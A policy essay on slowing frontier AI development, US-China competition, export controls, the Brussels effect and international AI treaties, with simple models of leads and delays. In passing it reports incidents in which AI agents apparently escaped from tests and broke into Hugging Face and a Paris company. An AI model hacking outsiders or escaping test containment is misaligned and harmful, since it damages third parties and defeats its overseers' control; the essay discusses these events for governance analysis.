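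Slowing alone gains less time if the danger is as close as Amodei fears. Suppose American labs would reach the dangerous capability in nine months at their old pace. Halving that pace would delay them by nine months, to month 18, whatever the dependence share *d*. If their lead is eight months and *d* = 0.6, Chinese labs would get there in about month 24, so the Americans would still be first. If *d* = 0, Chinese labs would get there in month 17, a month before the Americans.

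Altman agreed in a post the same day that companies needed to pace the frontier, and he promised to admit independent evaluators as well (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk also supported the proposal.

In November, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, considers the power to stop a training run the most far-reaching part. An agency could block a model inside the company if it was too capable for its safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. In September, Amodei had also considered capping the compute companies use to improve capabilities. He now prefers limits tied to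 capability, because they let a company go faster by making its models safer.

Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing the third. The first reason depends on how far followers would get on their own, so it is weaker if *d* is high. The other two don't depend on China, and someone who doubts that developers can make AI safe would reject his position even if no rival existed.

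### Replies from Washington and Beijing

US House Speaker Mike Johnson answered in September that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs to be accountable for what they made but also stressed the importance of staying ahead of China. Qi (2026) reports both statements in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. President Trump posted repeatedly on his social network about winning in AI, and Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

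Johnson objected to a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. Under a moratorium (*s* = 0), with a six-month lead and no dependence, China would draw level in six months, compared with five years under a 10% slowdown. Johnson's objection is stronger against a slowdown that Congress could not easily reverse, since lawmakers might notice too late that the lead had gone. Amodei quotes Bessent's warning about a Chinese lead and agrees with it, so the two differ mainly on how much of the American lead to use for safety.

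Hal Brands takes a position between them in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). He thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind China, but must make a serious effort to obtain similar restraint from China.

In China, officials and commentators focused on the restrictions that came with the plan. The commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted several experts who saw the proposed slowdown and the refusal of a moratorium as two ways to contain China. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, found it contradictory to ask China to cooperate while trying to hold it back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that no American company would really slow down: "They all want others to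 slow down while they keep running."

The experts are right that containment is part of the plan, since Amodei wrote that he wants to widen the American lead. This does not show that he invented the danger, because a government that feared both an accident and China would ask for caution at home and restrictions abroad. Ma's prediction now looks too strong, since by the end of November OpenAI had disclosed that it paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic had announced its own delay.

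China's reaction affects how much delay the leader gains, even if that reaction is unfair. If Beijing believes that an American slowdown is meant to keep China behind, it has a reason to spend more on independent research. In the example with an eight-month lead, a quarter more effort removed about seven of the leader's 20 months. Amodei's restrictions might reduce Chinese effort by more than resentment increases it, but nobody has shown which effect is larger.

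### Doubts about what a lead brings

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A higher test score does not by itself give a country more drones. In Bauschard's view, a lead matters when it provides a specific capability that the other side cannot counter and that lasts beyond the next release. An example would be a Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or repair.

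He also notices that Amodei fears AI might escape human control, yet assumes when he discusses China that it will obey whichever government built it. If a lab cannot control its model, building it first gives a government no power and brings the accident sooner. Amodei could answer that this is why he wants to use the lead to work on safety. But then the lead protects people only if developers do use it that way, and a company under commercial pressure may not.

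A very large lead could be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. If so, the longer lead that Amodei wants as a cushion could make war more likely. This warning is speculative, as is the claim that a Chinese lead of a few months would let China dominate democracies.

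These doubts weaken Johnson's objection more than they weaken the case for slowing down. If leading by a few months in model scores gives a country little power, the United States gives up little by using those months for testing.

The United States might also keep an advantage during a slowdown by running more copies of its models. By Parrack's figures, it could run about nine times as many as China even if the two countries' models became equally good. Parrack argues that this would provide several AI defenders for every AI attacker. The compute would have to be available for defence, but private companies own most of it and use it to serve customers.

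### One company slowing alone

A company can gain much less time by slowing down alone than a country can. When the United States slows all its labs, the next developer is months behind, but when only Anthropic slows down, the next developer may be OpenAI, a few weeks behind. If the gap were one month, the model would give a delay of one month with no dependence and two and a half months with *d* = 0.6. In a passage quoted by Downes (2026), a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic itself said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider debate that was missing.

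That is a retreat from Anthropic's earlier position. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which set rules for when it could train and release stronger models, the company promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In February 2026, it revised the policy and dropped that unilateral promise, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Senator Bernie Sanders still held the company to the old wording in August, in a letter demanding that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause, which Mowshowitz printed in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

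The argument about competitors is arithmetically sound, but it also benefits Anthropic, since a company that need not stop alone can keep selling. It applies poorly to governments. A US law would bind OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic, so Anthropic would no longer lose ground to them by keeping its promise.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects the argument even for a single lab. He thinks frontier research had become so dangerous by August 2026 that the labs were no longer in the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each lab does better by continuing whatever the others do. In his view, a lab would be right to stop alone, and stopping would also make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced but had become less sure of his own view. The right choice depends on how large the danger is. If a lab thinks its next model has a small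 chance of causing a disaster, it may worry more about a rival's gain, but if the chance is high enough, it should stop even if nobody follows.

Some evidence suggests that companies can influence each other without stopping development. Amodei writes that when recruits tell the firms they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those firms almost always become more interested in it. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but on the day Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, Altman promised to do the same. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators will achieve much without a law behind them. Bank supervisors can challenge a bank because the government sends them, while an evaluator whom Anthropic admits voluntarily may hope to work there.

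By the end of November, Anthropic had slowed down a little on its own, delaying its next model by six weeks, to January, and moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called the delay "very substantial". It is about a quarter of a six-month American lead over China, but it may be longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Unless other American labs also wait, it will delay the world frontier by less than six weeks.

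## Using national law to affect what happens abroad

Only a country with frontier labs can gain time by slowing them down. But any government can use its own law in other ways, some of which change what people do abroad. A unilateral policy can work in at least five ways before any other state adopts a similar one.

| Use | How it works | What it needs | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
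| Protecting people at home | The law prevents harm inside the country, whoever built the AI | A harm that the country can block, and officials who can detect breaches | The harm continues through products or events outside the law |
| Setting conditions for access to a large market | Foreign companies comply to keep their customers, and may then comply everywhere | A market too valuable to leave, and a product that is costly to split into versions | Companies make a local version or stay away, or the government softens the rule |
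| Controlling a key input | The country withholds something that others need and cannot make | Few suppliers, who act together, and no quick substitute | Rivals get the input elsewhere or learn to make it |
| Testing rules that others can copy | One country bears the cost of the experiment and others adopt what worked | Published results, and governments with similar aims | Nobody copies the rule, or others copy its mistakes |
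| Showing good faith before negotiations | The country gives something up to show that it wants a deal | A sacrifice that is costly and that the other side can check | The other side suspects a trick, or accepts the advantage and offers nothing |

### Protecting people at home

A law that makes hospitals keep backups protects patients whichever country the attacker's AI model came from. A government can also regulate developers directly if they are based in its country. The United States has tried this with a binding state law and a voluntary national pledge.

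California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, it requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, accept yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry then weakened SB 53.

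California's first AI safety law did not cover the incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One reason is probably that, under the law, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Wiener considers the choice of a narrower law a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). The agencies had to consider subjects including compulsory independent checks, auditors inside the companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses.

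California also took OpenAI to court in November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation and answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). If that is true, a wider definition of "incident" won't be enough, because the state will still depend on the company to tell it what happened.

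The national pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor judges whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

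| | SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Outside audit | Not required | Promised |
| Models that hack outsiders during tests | The July break-in fell outside the law | Companies should prevent it |
| Penalty for a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

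On paper, the accord goes further than the law, but nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Altman told *Vanity Fair* that it was "much better than nothing" (Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*).

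David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the accord as better than waiting for an international agreement. He is right that it was faster, since treaties usually take years. But Congress could have written the same four layers into law without waiting for a treaty, and a law would still bind a company that changed its mind. The accord mentions that codifying the measures may eventually make sense. Until then, the clearest sign of failure would be a signatory skipping its outside audit without consequences.

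### Setting conditions for access to a large market

In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies may follow the rules worldwide because this is easier than making two products (the de facto effect), and governments may copy the rules into their own law (the de jure effect). In Bradford's theory, the effect depends on five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, a preference for strict rules, a target that cannot easily move away (such as consumers), and a product that companies cannot cheaply split into versions.

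A company's choice comes down to four amounts. Let *E* be its profit from Europe before the cost of the rule, *K* the cost of meeting the rule there, *V* the cost of keeping a separate European version, and *X* the cost of following the rule in the rest of the world as well. The company stays in Europe if

*E* > *K* + min(*V*, *X*),

and if it stays, it follows the rule worldwide only when *X* is smaller than *V*.

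Suppose an American developer makes $500 million a year in Europe and would spend $50 million to meet a rule there. If the rule requires a safety test before release, one test serves every market, so *X* is close to zero, while *V* is the cost of training a second model. The developer therefore keeps one model, and users everywhere benefit from the test. If the rule bans a popular feature, obeying it worldwide might cost $200 million in lost sales, whereas switching the feature off for Europeans might cost $5 million. Europeans then get a version without the feature, and nothing changes for users elsewhere.

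So the de facto effect should be stronger for rules on how developers train and test a model than for rules on what the finished product may do. A company can also delay a product's release in Europe, as Google did with Bard in 2023.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. They tentatively forecast both the de facto and de jure effects for parts of the Act. They thought the de facto effect was particularly likely for large American companies with systems that the Act calls high-risk, such as software for ranking job applicants.

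Nobody can test that part of the forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is still a bad sign for the theory, which depends on a regulator that wants strict rules. Chatham House attributes the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and a wish for growth.

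The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to investigate their developers and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that escaped from tests, and that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

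Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers dispute that reading (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

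How far European law applies inside American labs depends on the answer. If the Commission is right, access to the European market gives it a say in how OpenAI tests a model before release, but if the lawyers are right, the EU would have little power over a developer's most dangerous models as long as they were kept for internal use. California's law had a similar gap. Both laws may have it because legislators were thinking mainly about products and disasters, and the break-in at Hugging Face was neither.

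The de jure effect is less evident. Chatham House finds that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI", and that many governments that might have copied the EU have turned elsewhere. Some have given up on hard regulation, while others look to different regional bodies or to the United States and China. Chatham House attributes this partly to Europe having few frontier companies and making few chips, and partly to money. The EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing the Act, while industry estimates put the largest data-centre companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026.

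Chatham House offers weaker evidence against the de facto effect. It reports that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though it calls the code contested, non-binding and vulnerable to political pressure. A company that assesses a model's risks under the code usually sells the same model in Brazil. It is hard to say how much the code has changed what these companies do, because several of them already had their own safety frameworks.

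A smaller country has less to offer in exchange for compliance. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, hoped a planned British law could have a "London Effect". They suggested covering any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. To avoid claiming too much power over foreigners, British officials would rely on foreign regulators' assurances where these were credible and step in directly only in emergencies. A London Effect was unlikely without a law, and Chatham House reports that the government that had promised AI regulation concentrated instead on attracting American investment.

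### Controlling a key input

Export controls work even on companies that don't want to sell in the country imposing them. The United States uses its position in advanced chips to constrain Chinese labs, which must train smaller models or serve fewer users if they cannot get enough chips. Chips are also easier to control than algorithms because they are physical goods from a few suppliers, while an algorithm can be emailed abroad.

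Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the US Senate in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers made about a hundred times as many of them (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Together, these figures imply a 400-fold advantage in computing power. Somala and Bye later estimated Nvidia's advantage over Huawei at only about 25-fold, which is still very large. China's output may have grown between the two estimates, and they don't cover quite the same chips.

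The American controls depend partly on other governments. American officials had to persuade the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines from China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, says that Washington's 2022 rules forced Japan and the Netherlands into the contest with China against their will. If either country stopped cooperating, China could probably catch up sooner.

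American policy has also changed direction several times. The broad controls began in October 2022, and the Biden administration expanded them when companies found ways around them. In January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025, the government banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but it reversed the ban in July. That December, Chhabra asked the Senate to keep the more powerful H200 out of China. Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers.

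Even a steady ban on sales would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centres abroad. The US government closed part of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on shipments.

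Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires suppliers of advanced chips to have a licence if they know that a data centre, in any country, will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 such chips, less than 1% of the Horinger site's estimated capacity. Data centres that share work through a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

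The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The US commerce secretary considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries "higher-than-normal" (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect will not be visible before mid-February 2027.

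Whether the controls have worked so far depends on what they were meant to achieve. China is two years behind in data centres, which suggests that the controls have limited its compute. But its models are only months behind, so the controls have not kept it far from the frontier. If the new rule works, the gap between models should widen during 2027. Moonshot itself expects the gap to widen if it loses all its overseas computing.

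The Cairo Review essay argues that the controls have done more harm than good. It puts the chip industry's losses, including those of American companies, at hundreds of billions of dollars. It also cites China's retaliatory restrictions on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, and Huawei's effort to build an entire chip supply chain inside China. The essay contends that the controls have made China a more determined competitor and blocked an international system for AI safety.

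The controls may plausibly push China toward self-sufficiency, but the effect is hard to measure. China adopted its Made in China 2025 plan for advanced manufacturing in 2015, long before these controls, so Huawei would have been working on better chips anyway. The controls probably gave it more customers and more government support. If so, the United States is accepting a smaller advantage in the 2030s in return for a larger one now. That exchange is worthwhile if the most dangerous AI is likely to arrive within two or three years, but not if it is likely to take fifteen.

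China has taken part in some international AI safety efforts despite the controls, so the claim that the controls have blocked cooperation is too strong. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, a year after the first broad controls, and the essay itself describes how China presented its own AI safety institute in Paris in February 2025. But the distrust is real, and China's commerce ministry called Amodei's slowdown plan a Cold War script. A government that restricts a rival's access to chips will find it harder to convince the rival that its other AI policies are about safety.

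### Testing rules that others can copy

A government that regulates early has to find out for itself what works. Others can then copy its rules without repeating its mistakes, if someone publishes the results. American states have begun to do this. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that New York and Illinois have joined California in enacting frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements SB 53 to matter for AI governance worldwide.

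Given the Hugging Face break-in, a legislature that copies California's SB 53 now should define incidents more broadly than California did. If New York and Illinois used a definition as narrow as California's, they should amend it. However, courts could strike down such a law before anyone learns whether it works. Moses notes that a task force in the US Justice Department targets California's AI laws, among others.

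The American ban on certain aerosols shows what an early national rule can and cannot do. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1978, the United States banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of its CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while the European Community made only a modest cut. Manufacturers switched to other propellants or to pumps, so consumers could still buy much the same deodorant.

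World production of CFCs fell for some years, then rose again in the 1980s because companies were using more of them in refrigeration, foams and solvents. By 1986, scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. That year, the main American industry group came out in favour of international limits, partly because it feared more rules that would bind American companies but not their European competitors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, nine years after the American ban, and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

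The United States would have gained from the Montreal Protocol's cuts even if it had made them alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reproduces US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the country would receive benefits of $1,373 billion by acting alone and $3,575 billion under the protocol, at a cost of $21 billion in either case. Acting alone would therefore have brought a net benefit of more than $1.3 trillion, though only 38% of the total benefits expected under the treaty.

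AI resembles the CFC case in that a few large companies dominate production. American AI companies that face strict rules at home might also come to want a treaty that binds their foreign competitors. The comparison is weaker in other ways. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the sum of all countries' emissions, whereas some AI dangers are weakest-link risks, which depend on the country with the poorest safeguards. Companies also had cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans, but no known substitute gives a country the abilities of a frontier model without its dangers. Governments may also be reluctant to limit AI because they think it could decide a war, a concern that did not apply to CFCs in spray cans.

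The ozone case is therefore a better guide for safety measures than for limits on capability. If one country required its labs to use a new method of containing agents during tests, and the method proved cheap, other governments would have little reason to refuse it.

### Showing good faith before negotiations

Good faith is hard to show with words, because a government that planned to cheat would say the same things. A sacrifice is more convincing because such a government would be less willing to make it, but the other side must be able to see that the sacrifice is real.

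On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and committed the United States to destroying its stocks and limiting its research to defence, whatever other countries did. He also supported the aims of a British draft treaty. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate one on biological weapons. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

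American restraint probably helped bring about the treaty, but it didn't restrain the Soviet Union. The treaty had no inspections, and a country that suspected cheating could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In the years after signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

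Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They thought the Americans had only hidden their work. The United States had given up its biological weapons, but Soviet scientists had no way to confirm it.

Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons was sound despite the Soviet violation, because the reasons for it didn't depend on Soviet compliance. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials doubted that germs would be much use in battle. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. But the violation left everyone exposed to accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk, which the United States could not prevent by renouncing its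 own weapons.

AI, like biological weapons, is easy to hide in some respects. A defensive biological laboratory looks much like an offensive one, and an outsider looking at a data centre's roof cannot tell whether the computers inside are training a hacking model or serving customers. The data centres themselves are easier to find, as the satellite study of Horinger showed. The largest difference is how much the United States would have to give up. Nixon gave up a weapon that the armed forces could do without, whereas frontier AI may be the country's most valuable technology, and private companies own most of it.

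A government looking for a similar gesture would do better to start with one that does it little harm even if the other side cheats. For example, the United States could invite Chinese experts to watch it test a model for dangerous abilities, while keeping the model's weights and the most sensitive results secret. China would then have some evidence that American safety testing was real, and the United States would have lost little if China offered nothing in return.

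## Weighing sovereignty against common rules

A government that acts alone can repeal its own law whenever it likes. Under a common rule it gives up some of that freedom, and critics of international AI policy call this a loss of sovereignty. They use the word for at least four things:

- legal authority, a state's right to make and enforce the law on its own territory
- democratic control, its citizens' power to choose and replace the people who make the law
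- technological freedom, its ability to build, buy and run the AI it wants
- security, its ability to protect itself against rivals

A country can have one kind of sovereignty without having much of another. If the mid-sized country's hospitals depend on an American model, its parliament has full legal authority over the hospitals but little technological freedom. Governments also trade one kind for another. NATO members accept a duty to help defend each other because it makes them safer, even though it narrows their choices. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes a similar decision for nations about which AI components to control and which dependencies to accept.

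International rules differ in which of the four they threaten:

| Common rule | Legal authority | Democratic control | Technological freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report serious incidents | Slight loss | Slight loss | Almost no loss | Some loss if reports reveal weaknesses |
| Shared safety tests before release | Some loss if foreign testers can block a model | Some loss if unelected experts set the pass mark | Some loss through delay | Some loss, because testers learn what a model can do |
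| Cap on training | Large loss | Large loss if the cap is hard to change | Large loss, especially for latecomers | Gain if rivals comply, large loss if they cheat |
| Chips that a foreign government can switch off | Large loss | Large loss | Large loss | Large loss for countries that make no chips |

### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve particular people's needs. In his view, central bureaucracies would slow the spread of AI, and controls adopted in the name of safety could become tools of tyranny. He supports some regulation by sector, under national law.

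Kratsios had already told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control" by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects this position to doubts about existential risk, which Kratsios called an "ideological fixation". Someone who does not expect a catastrophe has little reason to accept the constraints of a treaty meant to prevent one.

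Trump repeated the objection on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting (APEC) in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that need careful management. Reports of his next sentence differ. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) reports that he opposes "any form of robust regulation", which would include strict American laws. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he opposes global regulation that could stifle AI, which is closer to what Kratsios had said. According to the Chinese account of his talks with President Xi Jinping, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

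The administration does accept some joint statements. Nawar notes in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that the United States and China were among 86 countries that endorsed the New Delhi summit's voluntary declaration. Washington had refused to endorse the previous year's Paris text because it seemed to make top-down constraints possible.

Kratsios is right about most uses of AI. A Kenyan court and a Texan school need different rules, and neither needs a global body to set them. But his argument doesn't fit an agent that escapes from a test in California and breaks into a company in Paris. The French victims are particular people too, and they can't vote in American elections. Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States, so most users are already subject to a foreign country's decisions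 about these models.

### Treaties that bind only the careful

Keegan McBride and Adam Thierer (2025) are more concerned with security. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an essay for the national security site Lawfare, they argue that countries can't agree on what makes a model safe or "aligned", since people within a single country already disagree. Even with an agreed definition, inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code that companies and governments guard closely. They add that states cheat when their security is at stake. A treaty would therefore, they conclude, hold back the United States while its rivals caught up or overtook it. They approve of dialogue but think it foolish for the country to "tie its own hands".

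The first step of the argument is a much stronger objection to broad treaties about values than to narrow treaties. Governments that disagree about free speech can still agree that a lab must keep a hacking model off the internet while testing it.

The claim about cheating has some historical support. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a vast scale, but that treaty had no inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors could watch as the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice the 846 destroyed by the United States. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. This record is mixed, but it doesn't fit McBride and Thierer's statement that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations".

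A treaty also need not leave the careful side exposed, because international law lets a state suspend its duties after a serious breach by another party. How well this protects the state depends largely on how soon it learns of the breach. Suppose the United States and China both stop training while the United States is six months ahead, and China secretly resumes at its old pace. If inspectors notice within two months, American labs can restart with a four-month lead. If inspectors take a year, McBride and Thierer are right, because the United States restarts six months behind.

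### Rules that freeze the present order

China's official position gives great weight to sovereignty but does not reject common rules. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) says every country has the right to choose its own path in AI, and opposes technological monopolies and rules that one country imposes on others. It also calls for global standards for testing the risks of large models. China seems more concerned with who writes common rules than with whether they exist. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) reports that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members.

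Chinese experts are warier of rules that would slow development. Xin Qiang of Fudan University says AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). In December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, rejected American calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount" (Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

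Many developing countries have the same worry, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent for it. The treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon before 1967, and bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India called this discriminatory and never joined. A cap on AI training could have a similar effect. If governments banned all training above a level that only American and Chinese labs had passed, those labs would keep their models and nobody else could legally match them.

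In a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to compute and data. A Fudan University report goes further and argues that inclusion depends less on "seats at the table" than on whether countries can evaluate models and regulate what they buy. It recommends funding for training and testing, contracts that don't lock a country into one supplier, and duties that start later for countries with little capacity.

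These measures would answer much of the objection, but somebody has to fund them. A cap would also need a concession, such as a promise by the leading countries to shut down their strongest models or share those models' medical and scientific uses. Later start dates do little harm while the exempt countries train no models near the frontier. But if a developer could move its training to an exempt country, the exemption would encourage regulatory arbitrage.

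### Slow bargaining, one mistake everywhere and concentrated power

International lawmaking can be extremely slow. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, put liability for harm from lawful but dangerous activities on its agenda in 1978. It finished in 2006 with a set of draft principles, according to a United Nations account of its work. AI technology would change several times over in those 28 years. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) also warns of a brittle institution, which governments find hard to repair once they have built it badly.

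*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore advises the United States to develop good rules at home and design them for export. Chances to cooperate may be brief, and a country with working rules is readier to use them. This is sensible advice, and the country loses nothing by following it if no chance comes. It also fits the response to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. Within five months, governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. The drawback of waiting for such a chance is that it may come from a disaster.

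Uniform rules also prevent countries from comparing different approaches. Suppose ten countries each choose a method for testing models, and each has an independent 20% chance of choosing one that fails. The chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million, so at least one country will almost certainly find a method that the others can copy. If all ten adopt one common method, that chance rises to 20%.

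But the same figures support a common rule when one country's failure is enough to harm all of them. If ten countries choose their methods separately, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, compared with 20% if they all use the same method. Governments can keep some of the advantages of both approaches by agreeing on the result, such as "no model escapes during a test", and letting each country find its own method.

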